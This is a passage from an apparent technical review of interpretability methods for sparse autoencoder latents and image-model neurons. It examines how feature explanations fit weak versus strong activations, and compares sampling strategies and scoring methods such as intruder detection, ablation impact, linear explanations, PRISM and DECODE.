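In the real examples, the marks show where the latent is active, while in the intruder they fall on arbitrary tokens. If a latent is active on the word "is", the rater can find the intruder by looking for a passage with a different word marked, without understanding the context in which "is" matters. In this respect the task is more like fuzzing than detection, and it may make a latent that depends on subtle context look easier to interpret than it is.

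### Whether strong and weak activations mean the same thing

The task tests whether passages within a decile belong together, so high accuracy in every decile would not prove that a latent has one meaning. If the passages that activate a latent strongly were all about bridges and those that activate it weakly were all about invoices, the rater would still succeed on both.

Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second version in which all five passages activate the latent, but four come from one decile and the fifth from another. If activation showed only whether a concept was present, raters should do no better than the 20% expected from guessing. If its strength reflected a degree, such as how formal a text is, neighbouring deciles should be harder to tell apart than distant ones, and it should make little difference which of the two deciles the intruder came from.

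Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder, the one passage from a different activation decile, 51% of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other four passages came from the highest. With the deciles reversed, it found the intruder around 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. When most of the passages came from low deciles, it almost never beat chance, whichever decile the intruder came from.

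The 51% is strong evidence against the idea that most of these latents signal one concept regardless of strength. The asymmetry doesn't fit a simple scale either. Plausibly, strong passages resemble each other while weak ones vary. A weak passage would then stand out among four strong ones, but a strong passage among four weak ones would look like the most typical of the group, so the model would pick something else. The model still found the intruder less often than when the intruder did not activate the latent at all, so strong and weak passages have something in common.

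An explanation based on a feature's top activations may be incorrect even if the weak activations are coherent, because the weak activations may share a different pattern.

The researchers also tried a test that takes less compute and uses a 22-million-parameter embedding model instead of a large language model. The model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the test measures whether passages that activate the feature are closer to each other than to passages that don't. High deciles were again easier than low ones. When the test had to separate one decile from another, the results were close to guessing except for the highest decile, where the AUROC (the probability of ranking a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one) was between 0.64 and 0.70.

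This test had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for a language model doing the intruder task. The researchers suspect that the embedding model responds to the general content of a passage and makes little use of the marks. This makes the test's poor results on weak activations hard to interpret, because the passages may lack a common pattern, or the pattern may lie in a few tokens that hardly affect the embedding.

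### How steep the decline is

The studies of SAE latents agree on the direction. People, fixed rules and language models all find that strong activations are easier to match to one description, or to each other, than weak ones. The steepness differs a great deal:

| Study | What it tested | Change from strong to weak activations |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One latent, with a rule for Arabic script | 98% Arabic tokens at activations above 5, 25% when barely active |
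| Bricken and colleagues | 162 latents and neurons, with one human rater | Lower intervals fit the interpretation less well |
| Templeton and colleagues | Four selected latents, with ratings by Claude 3 Opus | Close fit for strong activations, looser fit for weak ones |
| Paulo and colleagues | More than 500 latents, with detection and fuzzing | Accuracy falls toward the lowest deciles, faster for explanations written from top examples |
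| Paulo and Belrose | 56 latents, with intruder detection | Accuracy up to 20% higher in the highest decile than in the lowest, which stays above chance |

The two numerical results are on different scales. Guessing gives 20% accuracy in the intruder task, while a random token from the corpus has a 0.13% chance of being Arabic. If a rater either recognises the pattern or guesses, an accuracy of *p* means the rater recognised it in (*p* − 0.2)/0.8 of the prompts. The human averages of 78% on the highest deciles and 65% overall then correspond to recognition rates of about 73% and 56%, so the difference in recognition is larger than the difference in accuracy.

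The choice between intervals and deciles matters even more. If a feature's non-zero activations follow an exponential distribution with a maximum ten times the mean, the lowest of eleven equal-width intervals contains about 60% of the active tokens, and the eight highest together contain about 6.5%. The highest decile begins at 23% of the maximum, inside the third interval from the bottom. A decline in scores across the eight highest intervals would therefore fall entirely within the highest decile, and a study that averages scores by decile would not show it.

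Conversely, about six deciles would fit into the lowest interval, so ratings by interval can't distinguish the weakest activations from those near the middle of the ranking. Sampling the intervals evenly also gives strong activations far more weight than their share of the active tokens warrants. For a feature like this one, the lowest interval would receive a ninth or less of the ratings despite holding most of the active tokens. This weighting matters when interpreting the median rating of 12 for latents.

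Finally, one SAE may keep weak activations that another would remove. The SAEs in the intruder study keep the 32 largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. Those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet have no fixed limit and average up to 300 active latents per token. A fixed limit can remove many of the weak activations that would otherwise fill the lowest decile, which may be one reason accuracy in the intruder study fell only moderately.

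## What weak and mid-range activations contain and whether they matter

Explanations score lower on weak activations, but the scores don't show what the explanations miss. An explanation written from top-activating examples may still be good enough if weak activations mean the same thing as strong ones or have almost no effect on the subject model's output. But if weak activations mean something else and do affect the output, the explanation leaves out part of what the feature does.

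### A second meaning at lower strength

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, whose meaning changes with activation strength. Each neuron applies one filter across the whole image, producing a grid of values that they averaged into a single activation. They divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal-width intervals and plotted the classes of the images in each.

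Neuron 136, near the end of the network, responds most strongly to images of snow and skiing, and more weakly to images of dog-like animals. Explanation methods that focus on the strongest activations missed the response to dogs. Sled dogs may be one link between the two, but the explanation "snow" would still fail to predict the neuron's response to a dog indoors.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a similar case in SmolLM2 135M. The feature comes from a skip-transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. In its top seven activation deciles, the feature seems to be active inside docstrings, the descriptive notes in Python code. In the lower deciles, it is active on many kinds of text unrelated to code. The explainer read examples from all the deciles, but its explanation begins "Special characters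 and symbols used for various purposes" and mentions neither docstrings nor the other text.

When a neuron has two meanings, its top examples are misleading if one meaning consistently activates it more weakly than the other. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* mentions a neuron in an older vision model that is active on both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If both kinds of image activate it equally strongly, its top examples will include both.

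Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well activation strength separates meanings by comparing each feature's activations on different classes of text, such as world, sports, business and science news. Some features had almost the same distribution for every class, while others had clearly separate ranges. The paper's separability score runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. On the news data, the average score was 0.37 for dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's hidden state, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and 0.71 for one with about 65,000.

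Fereidouni and colleagues treat high separability as good, because the strength of an activation then indicates the concept. But it can also lead an explanation based on top examples to describe only the class with the highest activation range. The averages don't show how often this happens, since a latent active on only one class also scores 1.

### A milder degree of the same meaning

Neuron 140 in ResNet-50 is active on birds over most of its range, but the type of bird varies with activation strength. An explanation based on its top images could name one type and miss the others. That error is much less serious than missing the dogs, and a scorer that gives partial credit would penalize it less.

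SAE latents can also activate weakly on text that fits a looser version of their main meaning. Templeton and colleagues found that their transit infrastructure latent activates strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The common idea may be passage through something, which would be hard to guess from the top examples.

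They also suggest that strength could represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. In that case, the Golden Gate Bridge latent should be weakly active on text that might be about the bridge, whereas if strength represents degree, the latent can be weakly active on text that is clearly about another landmark. Researchers don't yet know which reading is right in general. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE latents to test hypotheses about collections of text, describes activation strength as poorly understood and by default records only whether a latent is active.

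### Interference and encoder error

A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions are nearly perpendicular. Each concept then adds a little to the readings for others. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a concept present at strength 10 along one adds 1 to the reading along the other. Templeton and colleagues list this interference as a possible cause of weak activations, and point out that it could affect the subject model's own features as well as the SAE.

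*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) concludes that interference alone is unlikely to explain how many latents, and which ones, stop being active when an adjective is added to a text. The automated explanations of these latents also scored slightly lower than those of latents that stayed active, which the paper treats as weak evidence that current explanations describe the disappearing latents less well.

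The encoder of a standard SAE can cause errors of its own. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains why. Let *p* be the reading along a latent's direction. With a scale *m* and a threshold *t*, the ReLU encoder computes

$$f = \begin{cases} m(p-t) & \text{if } p>t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold *t* determines both whether the latent is active and the point from which the encoder measures its strength, and these two roles conflict. Suppose *m* is 1 and the reading is 4 when the concept is present, but otherwise varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With *t* = 0, the latent has the correct strength of 4 when the concept is present, but it is also weakly active on half of all other tokens. With *t* = 1, it is active on only 2.3% of those tokens, but its strength when the concept is present falls to 3. Increasing *m* can restore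 the 4, but it distorts the differences between stronger and weaker cases.

Even a 2.3% false-positive rate is high for a rare concept. If the concept occurs on one token in 1,000, the latent has about 23 false activations, nearly all weak, for every true one. Its top examples would all fit the explanation even though most of its activations were errors.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs

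Oikarinen and Weng tested whether weaker activations affect the output by removing ResNet-50's neurons one at a time. They set a neuron's activation to zero, ran the network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and compared the results with those of the intact network. This is called ablation. The impact of neuron *k* on image *x* is

$$I_k(x)=\tfrac12\big(\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k(x)-\Delta L_k(x)\big)$$

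For ΔAcc, an image counts as 1 if the network classifies it correctly only with the neuron, −1 if only without it, and 0 otherwise. This value is then divided by the number of images the intact network classifies correctly. Δ*L* is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the intact network's total loss. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, so a positive impact means the neuron helps.

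Top Impact is the share of a neuron's total impact that falls on the fraction β of images with the highest activations:

$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|}\left|I_k(x_{(i)})\right|}{\sum_{x\in D}\left|I_k(x)\right|}$$

*D* is the set of images, and *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the image with the *i*-th highest activation. If every image had equal impact, Top Impact would equal β. The table shows averages over neurons. The last column is a benchmark that assumes each image's impact is proportional to its activation and that activations follow an exponential distribution, so the top fraction β of images accounts for β(1 − ln β) of the total impact.

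| Strongest images included | All layers | First layer | Last block of layers | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.258% | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.27% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.522% | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 10.22% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 31.42% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 33% |
| 50% | 77.46% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 85% |

The first two rows match the sets of images that two well-known explanation methods use. MILAN uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. Each of the 15 has about 8.6 times the impact of an average image, but there are so few of them that they account for little of the total impact. Images ranked between the top 10% and the top 50% account for 46% of the total, more than the entire top 10%.

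Averaged over all layers, the results are close to the benchmark, except that the weaker half of the images matters more than the benchmark predicts. The match may be partly luck, because the layers differ so much. In the first layer, the strongest tenth of images accounts for barely more than a tenth of the impact.

Many of the images that matter have activations far below the maximum. For four neurons in the last block whose ranges Oikarinen and Weng report in detail, the maximum activation is between 6.4 and 8.5, but the top tenth of images begins at about 1.0 to 1.2. An image can be in the top tenth with roughly a sixth of the maximum activation.

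Top Impact adds up the absolute size of each change, so small changes that help on one image and hurt on the next both count in full. The results therefore show that ordinary activations affect the output, but they don't establish that the effect is useful or has a pattern that can be described.

Oikarinen and Weng also adapted OpenAI's test of putting predicted activations back into the network, which comes closer to measuring what explanations capture. They scored how closely the network's loss on each image matched the original, on a scale where always predicting the neuron's mean scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. Three existing methods that concentrate on strong activations averaged between 0.01 and 0.02, while Oikarinen and Weng's explanations, fitted to the whole range, reached 0.07. Covering weaker activations improved the score but left most of the effect unexplained. They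 suspect that many neurons have no simple explanation, though poor explanations or a poor simulator could also be responsible.

### Whether the result carries over to SAE latents

The ResNet-50 percentages don't transfer directly to SAE latents, because setting a latent to zero changes nothing on tokens where it is already zero. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, the top 0.1% of tokens would account for the whole effect of zeroing it. A fair comparison has to rank only the tokens on which the latent is active.

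As a rough guide, if the benchmark held among active tokens, the 20 top-activating examples of a latent active on 2,000 tokens would account for 5.6% of its effect. If the effect grew with the square of the activation instead, they would account for 16%. Either way, a researcher who looked only at the top 20 would miss the activations that produce most of the effect.

Oikarinen and other colleagues nevertheless suggested in 2026 that top inputs may describe SAE latents better than neurons, because latents are more likely to have a single meaning. They didn't test this, since they only evaluated explanations of neurons. If a latent has one meaning at all strengths, its top examples can be representative even though they account for little of its effect. Some latents probably are like this, but the docstring feature and the Arabic latent, whose barely active tokens are mostly not Arabic, show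 that a researcher can't assume it of a particular feature.

### Whether weak SAE activations are mostly noise

Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned that very weak activations fit the explanations poorly, because they expected these activations not to be especially meaningful. They had found that rounding activations below a threshold to zero could make latents more specific without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. They also argued that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour.

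*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming latents after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent are irrelevant to the bridge. The weak activations could still be noise, but the name will usually mislead anyone who looks up the latents active on a given token, since the text is not about the bridge on most tokens where this latent is active.

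One way to deal with this is to ignore activations below some fraction of the latent's maximum. How much that discards depends heavily on the fraction. For a latent whose non-zero activations are exponential with a maximum ten times the mean, as in the earlier example, the losses are:

| Cut-off, as a share of the maximum | Active tokens removed | Summed activation removed | Summed squares removed |
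|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 30% | 95% | 80% | 58% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 96% | 88% |

A low cut-off can remove a large share of the active tokens with little loss. But someone who trusts a latent only above half its maximum activation ignores nearly all of its activity, and many tokens may then have no trusted latent.

The last column also shows why reconstruction error is a poor test of whether weak activations matter. If the latents' directions are roughly perpendicular, removing an activation adds about its square to the error. Removing 39% of a latent's active tokens then adds only about 1.4% of its summed squares, even if all those activations are meaningful. Templeton and colleagues' observation is therefore expected whether or not weak activations are noise. The subject model's loss is a better measure, but they don't report how rounding affected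 it. In an online discussion of their work, one commenter said, without giving figures, that removing smaller activations raises the model's loss, though less than removing larger ones.

The main argument against ignoring weak activations is that they can matter in circuits, the groups of features through which a model computes something. Later features depend on combinations of earlier ones, so a weak input can determine whether a later feature is active. Suppose a later feature is active only when the activations of a bridge latent and a positive-sentiment latent add up to more than 1. At 0.2 and 0.9 it is active, but if the 0.2 is set to zero it is not. A researcher who knows only what strong activations of the bridge latent mean can explain the later feature when that latent is strongly active, but not in this case. A behaviour could even depend on several weak activations at once without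 being mentioned in any of the latents' explanations.

### SAEs with a built-in threshold

Some newer SAEs are designed to remove weak activations. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) split the encoder into one part that determines whether a latent is active and another that sets its strength. The penalty that keeps most latents at zero applies only to the first part, so it no longer pushes the strengths of active latents below their correct values.

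*Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced a simpler design, the JumpReLU SAE, which sets every value below a positive threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses it, with a separate learned threshold θ for each latent:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

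Training penalises the number of active latents, whatever their strength. If a latent's direction is perpendicular to the others and has length 1, keeping an activation *f* reduces the squared error by about *f*². Keeping it lowers the total loss only if *f*² is larger than the penalty for one more active latent. The threshold therefore removes activations that contribute little to the reconstruction, but these may still be meaningful.

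Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They replaced a model's internal state with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss increased. Gated SAEs preserved the model's performance better than standard SAEs with the same average number of active latents, and typically needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

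This suggests that a good reconstruction doesn't need all the weak activations of a standard SAE. It doesn't show that those activations were noise, because the researchers trained new SAEs, which could represent the same information with other latents. Raters found gated latents about as interpretable as standard ones, with a difference of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, but they looked particularly at the highest-activating examples, so their ratings don't settle whether the weak activations were noise either.

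Quirke and colleagues went further and restricted activations to 0 or 1, so that a feature's strength could not carry extra information. The average explanation score rose, but so did the subject model's loss. The binary transcoders also had more features that were active on a very large share of tokens, and these features tended to score poorly. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the advantage in the smaller model disappeared, and binary features were often less interpretable than ordinary ones. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2 1.7B, binary features kept their advantage even with the weighting.

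Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information usually held in low deciles had moved into the very frequent features. If so, weak activations contain information that the reconstruction depends on, even if nobody can describe it. But making activations binary also removes the differences between strong activations, so the increase in loss can't be attributed to the weak ones alone.

### Telling noise from meaning

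A more direct test would be to zero only the activations below a cut-off in a trained SAE and measure the subject model's loss, repeating this at several cut-offs. As a control, one could shuffle each latent's weak activations among the tokens on which it is weakly active, which keeps their overall distribution but breaks their connection to the text. Shuffling should raise the loss if the variation among weak activations carries information that the model uses, and should have little effect if that variation is noise.

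The sign of the effect matters too, because random errors should help the model about as often as they hurt it. Their average effect on the loss should therefore be small, even when the absolute changes add up to a large total. A version of Top Impact that kept the signs could separate these cases better than the original.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measures how setting one latent to zero on a single token changes the model's scores for all possible next tokens. The changes were concentrated, equivalent to an even spread over 10–14% of the scores, compared with 60% for single positions in the residual stream. Researchers could split this measurement by activation strength, but removing a latent moves the model's internal state along the same direction whether the activation is weak or strong. A weak activation could therefore produce a similar pattern of smaller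 changes even if it was an error. To find out whether it was, researchers would also need to check whether it improved the prediction of the actual next token.

Experiments that suppress a concept offer some indirect evidence. Fereidouni and colleagues reduced each activation by an amount that depended on how likely the target concept was to be present at that activation strength. This raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, less than the other methods they compared. In 38 of 40 comparisons, it also removed concepts more selectively from SAE latents than from the model's own hidden state, while setting whole latents to zero did so in only 19. However, a method that scales each feature down according to how well it detects the concept, regardless of activation strength, did so in all 40. The gain may therefore come from gentler suppression rather than from different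 meanings at different strengths.

A recognisable pattern in weak activations isn't enough to show that they are meaningful. Raters in the intruder task did better than chance even in the lowest decile, but interference can also produce a pattern that raters can detect. If the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to the one for San Francisco, text about the city will activate the bridge latent slightly and consistently. Researchers can estimate this effect by multiplying the activation of every other active latent by the overlap between its direction and the bridge latent's encoder direction, then adding the results. If the sum accounts for the weak activation, interference is enough to explain it.

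Comparing separately trained SAEs can help identify encoder error. The second Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues found was more specific at low activations than the first, so some of the first latent's weak activations probably came from the SAE rather than from the subject model. Weak activations that recur across several SAEs are less likely to come from the training of any one SAE, though interference within the subject model could also make them recur.

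## Choosing the examples from which an explanation is written

An explainer can describe weak activations only if its prompt includes some. A researcher with room for 40 passages can use the 40 with the strongest activations (a top-k choice), draw 40 at random from all the passages that activate the feature (a uniform draw), or take a fixed number from each band of activation strength (a stratified draw).

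### What each draw contains

If a latent is active in 2,000 passages, the 40 strongest make up the top 2%. A draw of 40 stratified by decile takes four passages from each tenth of the ranking. A uniform draw of 40 also takes four from each tenth on average, and has only about a 1.5% chance of missing any given tenth. Either draw has roughly a one-in-three chance of including at least one of the 20 strongest passages.

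Stratifying by equal-width intervals would favour strong activations instead. For the exponential feature in the earlier example, about 29 of the 40 passages would come from the top eight of eleven intervals, compared with two or three in a uniform draw.

Paulo and colleagues compared all three rules on the same scoring set, using deciles for the stratified draw. These are the median scores:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
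|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Uniform draw | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified by decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (explanation assigned at random) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations written from the two broad samples score almost the same on fuzzing and detection, as expected given how similar the samples are. Their advantage over explanations written from top examples is modest but worthwhile. On fuzzing, it is about as large as the gain from showing 40 examples instead of 10, and larger than any difference between explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person. The detection gap of 0.02 is less certain, since the middle half of the scores spans about 0.2.

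The embedding test reverses the order, favoring explanations written from top examples. It uses an embedding model to measure whether passages that activate the feature are closer to the explanation than passages that don't. Paulo and colleagues compare this to a search, with the explanation as the query. Embedding scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing, so this result is weak evidence that top examples give better explanations overall. It does suggest that their explanations are easier to match by topic.

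With explanations written from top examples, the scorer was also better at rejecting silent passages and worse at recognising weakly active ones. For a rare feature, rejecting silent passages can matter more than balanced accuracy suggests. Suppose one passage in a thousand activates the feature. A narrow explanation that leads the scorer to accept 60% of active passages and 3% of silent ones has a precision of 2.0%. A broad explanation that leads it to accept 75% and 10% has a precision of 0.7%, despite its higher balanced accuracy.

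### One latent that needs weak examples and one that doesn't

Paulo and colleagues give two pairs of explanations that show how sampling examples from the whole distribution can help or hurt. Given the top examples of one latent, the explainer described a buffer as "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". Given examples from the whole distribution, it described "spatial or temporal separation (buffers, zones, or cushions)" and added colloquialisms such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". The second explanation is an odd mixture, but it scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the first. The latent seems to respond partly to the spelling, which was not apparent from the strongest examples.

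For another latent, the explanation written from the top examples was "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved, often mentioning leftovers". It scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The explanation written from randomly drawn examples began "Tokens often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which could describe almost any English sentence. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to guessing.

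The food explanation did this well on a test that drew equally from all ten deciles, so food must have predicted many of the weaker activations too. The explainer had missed this pattern in a mixed sample that contained it. A vague explanation written from a broad sample is therefore poor evidence that a latent has no clear meaning.

One remedy is to write an explanation from each kind of sample and keep the one that scores better on a broad test set. Writing explanations is much cheaper than scoring them. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 per million latents for writing and nearly $6,000 for detection scoring with the same model. The chosen explanation then needs to be scored again on fresh examples, because picking the higher of two noisy scores biases that score upwards.

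### Separate formulas and weighted sums

An explanation can also have several parts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes an image neuron by a logical formula such as "cat OR dog". The method first converts each activation to yes or no, and in practice it explains only the highest activations. *Towards a Fuller Understanding of Neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the method by dividing a neuron's activation range into five bands and searching for a separate formula for each.

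The clustered method can record a change of meaning directly, with one formula for the top band and another for a lower one. Oikarinen and Weng object that it gives each neuron 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways. An image may also fit the formulas for two bands, and then a reader can't tell how strongly the neuron should respond. Oikarinen and Weng argue that their own method, Linear Explanations, is about as complete and much simpler. But their experiments don't include the clustered method, so they don't measure its gain or directly support that claim.

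A linear explanation is a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x)=w_0+\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the predicted activation on image *x*, *P*(*c*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the image contains concept *c*ᵢ, and the weights *w* are specific to the neuron. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build a matrix *P* with the probability of every concept in every image. The probabilities come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. A calibration step aligns SigLIP's values with human labels.
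2. Record the neuron's activations *q* on the same images, and set aside 10% of the images for validation and 20% for testing.
3. Fit weights to the other 70%, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero:

$$\min_w\;\lVert w^\top P-q\rVert_2^2+\lambda\big(0.99\lVert w\rVert_1+0.005\lVert w\rVert_2^2\big)$$

4. Build the final explanation one concept at a time. At each round, try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights, refit without the penalty, and keep the one that most improves the correlation on the validation images. Stop at ten concepts, or when no candidate adds more than 0.02.

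The squared error in the third step covers every training image, whatever its activation, so no one has to decide separately which examples to show. For one ResNet-50 neuron that CLIP-Dissect labels "lobster", the method gives 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. The predicted activation is 2.92 for an image with a crab and no instrument, and 1.77 for one with a trumpet and no crab.

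The same formula cannot predict more than 4.22, although the neuron's activation exceeds 6 on some images. When an explanation is fitted to the whole range of activations, the few images that activate the neuron most strongly have little influence on the fit, so a linear explanation can underestimate the activations that a top-k explanation describes best.

Oikarinen and Weng scored explanations by simulation on all the test images, without oversampling strong ones. CLIP-Dissect, which uses each neuron's top 100 images, was the best of the older methods:

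| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, from labels | Linear, from SigLIP | Average concepts, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

Extra length can't explain the whole gain, because on the two vision transformers (ViT) the explanations average fewer than two concepts and still score at least twice as high as CLIP-Dissect's. But the method also has an advantage unrelated to covering weak activations, because it selects concepts by correlation and the test measures correlation.

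The model that simulated the activations was also a SigLIP model, though a different one from the explainer's. With a simulator from another family, the ResNet-50 score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 for SigLIP explanations and from 0.19 to 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect's, leaving SigLIP with a smaller but still large advantage.

### Several descriptions of the strongest activations

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies multi-part explanations to language models. PRISM averages a feature's activation over each excerpt and takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly through the top 1%. It embeds these excerpts and groups them into five clusters by content. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 highest-activating excerpts, so every feature gets five descriptions.

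For a neuron with a single meaning, the five descriptions are nearly the same. One neuron, for example, gets "units of time" for almost every cluster. The descriptions of another neuron, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. PRISM can therefore reveal several meanings among strong activations, but not a meaning confined to weaker ones, such as the dogs that moderately activate the "snow" neuron in ResNet-50.

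To score a description, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and measured how reliably the feature was more active on them than on random texts. A score of 0.5 is chance. For 60 GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85 and all five averaged 0.65, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single explanation.

Much of the gap between 0.85 and 0.64 comes from taking the best of five attempts. When the researchers gave each neuron five descriptions written for other neurons, the best of the five averaged 0.65. PRISM's descriptions do contain information about their neurons, since they beat these mismatched ones by 0.20 on the best score and by 0.13 on the average score. But the results don't show that a typical PRISM description is better than a single explanation of the usual kind.

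For SAE latents, the best of five descriptions scored no higher than the single description from an existing method. Both scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small, while on a Gemma model the best of five scored 0.54 and the existing method scored 0.58. The test may be poorly suited to latents, because a latent that rarely activates can be inactive on both texts in a comparison, and the published formula gives no credit for ties.

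The researchers also tried drawing excerpts from each quarter of the activation ranking. Descriptions written from the top quarter scored as well as those from the top 1%, probably because Gemini still read only the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster. Descriptions written from the bottom quarter averaged 0.53, about the same as mismatched descriptions. The low score is partly due to the test, which rewards descriptions of text that activates the feature more than random text does.

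PRISM takes about nine minutes per feature on one high-end GPU, while a linear explanation takes about four seconds. Using PRISM to describe an SAE with 16,384 latents would take more than 100 days on a single GPU.

### Failures that better examples may not fix

Every method so far assumes that the feature has a pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people check this assumption for 16,384 latents of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, it shows 20 examples, five from each of four activation bands, along with explanations from three language models. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort latents by whether the explanations fit and, if they didn't, why not.

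All three found that the problem was usually the latent itself. They labelled some latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Overall, 45% to 51% of latents were well explained, and 43% to 46% had "noisy activation", meaning that their examples shared no coherent pattern. Only 5% to 9% had a pattern that the explanations missed, either in the form of the words or in their context.

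The exact shares are unreliable. Kim and colleagues compared both the hand labels and the classifier's labels with a reference set that one of them compiled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The F1 score averaged over the categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the hand labels but only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. But the main finding doesn't depend on the classifier. The researchers blamed noisy activation for 69% to 81% of the unsatisfactory explanations they judged by hand, although the system had chosen those latents partly because they were hard to classify.

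The choice of examples affects this finding too. Three quarters of the examples come from below the strongest band, so a latent with a clear meaning only at its strongest activations can look noisy. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that latents with several meanings may need their own category. Some "noisy" latents might therefore have a good explanation with several parts, or a good short one limited to strong activations.

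The study can't show which explainer or sampling rule works best. Only Llama 3.1 70B received the 20 stratified examples, while the GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite explanations came from Neuronpedia and used different inputs. Differences among the three could come from the models or their inputs.

### When a short label is enough

Paulo and colleagues think shorter explanations are generally more useful, but the scores they use don't account for length. Length adds up quickly when someone looks at many features together. If 50 latents are active on a token and each has five descriptions, the reader would have 250 descriptions to read.

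A label written from top examples is enough for finding candidate latents by topic, if someone checks the candidates before relying on them. It is also enough for an alarm that responds only to strong activations, if the people who set the threshold have tested the label on activations above it. Including the threshold in the alarm's label, as in "Golden Gate Bridge, above half the maximum", helps prevent people from applying the label to weaker activations.

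Such a label is not enough for interpreting the latents active on an arbitrary token, tracing a circuit, or claiming that a feature never responds to some subject. These uses require a test over the whole activation range, and often an explanation with more than one part. The short label may still pass that test for a latent like the food one.

Some errors remain even with a perfect sample of active passages. One researcher in Kim and colleagues' study found a latent that was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and apparently on every word beginning with "sta" except "state", which activated a different latent. The explainer would never see "state" marked as active, so "words beginning with 'sta'" would look correct no matter which active passages it was given.

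## Testing explanations on inputs where the feature is silent

Only text that doesn't activate the latent could expose the mistake about "state", and for most SAE latents that is nearly all text. An explanation implies that the feature is active on all text that fits it and inactive on the rest, so it also predicts the zeros in the activation distribution. It can therefore fit every activation and still be wrong about most of the text it describes.

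### Base rates and precision

In the earlier worked example, the explanation fits 10% of the active tokens (100 of 1,000) and 1% of the silent ones (990 of 99,000). Suppose a researcher tests it on 100 active and 100 silent tokens, both drawn at random. On average the explanation fits ten of the active tokens and one of the silent ones, so the precision is

$$\frac{10}{10+1}\approx 91\%$$

In the corpus, where there are 99 silent tokens for each active one, it is

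$$\frac{100}{100+990}\approx 9\%$$

The explanation makes errors at the same rate in both cases, and only the mix of tokens differs. If *P* is precision, π is the feature's density, *R* is recall and *F* is the share of silent inputs that the explanation wrongly fits, then

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R}{F}$$

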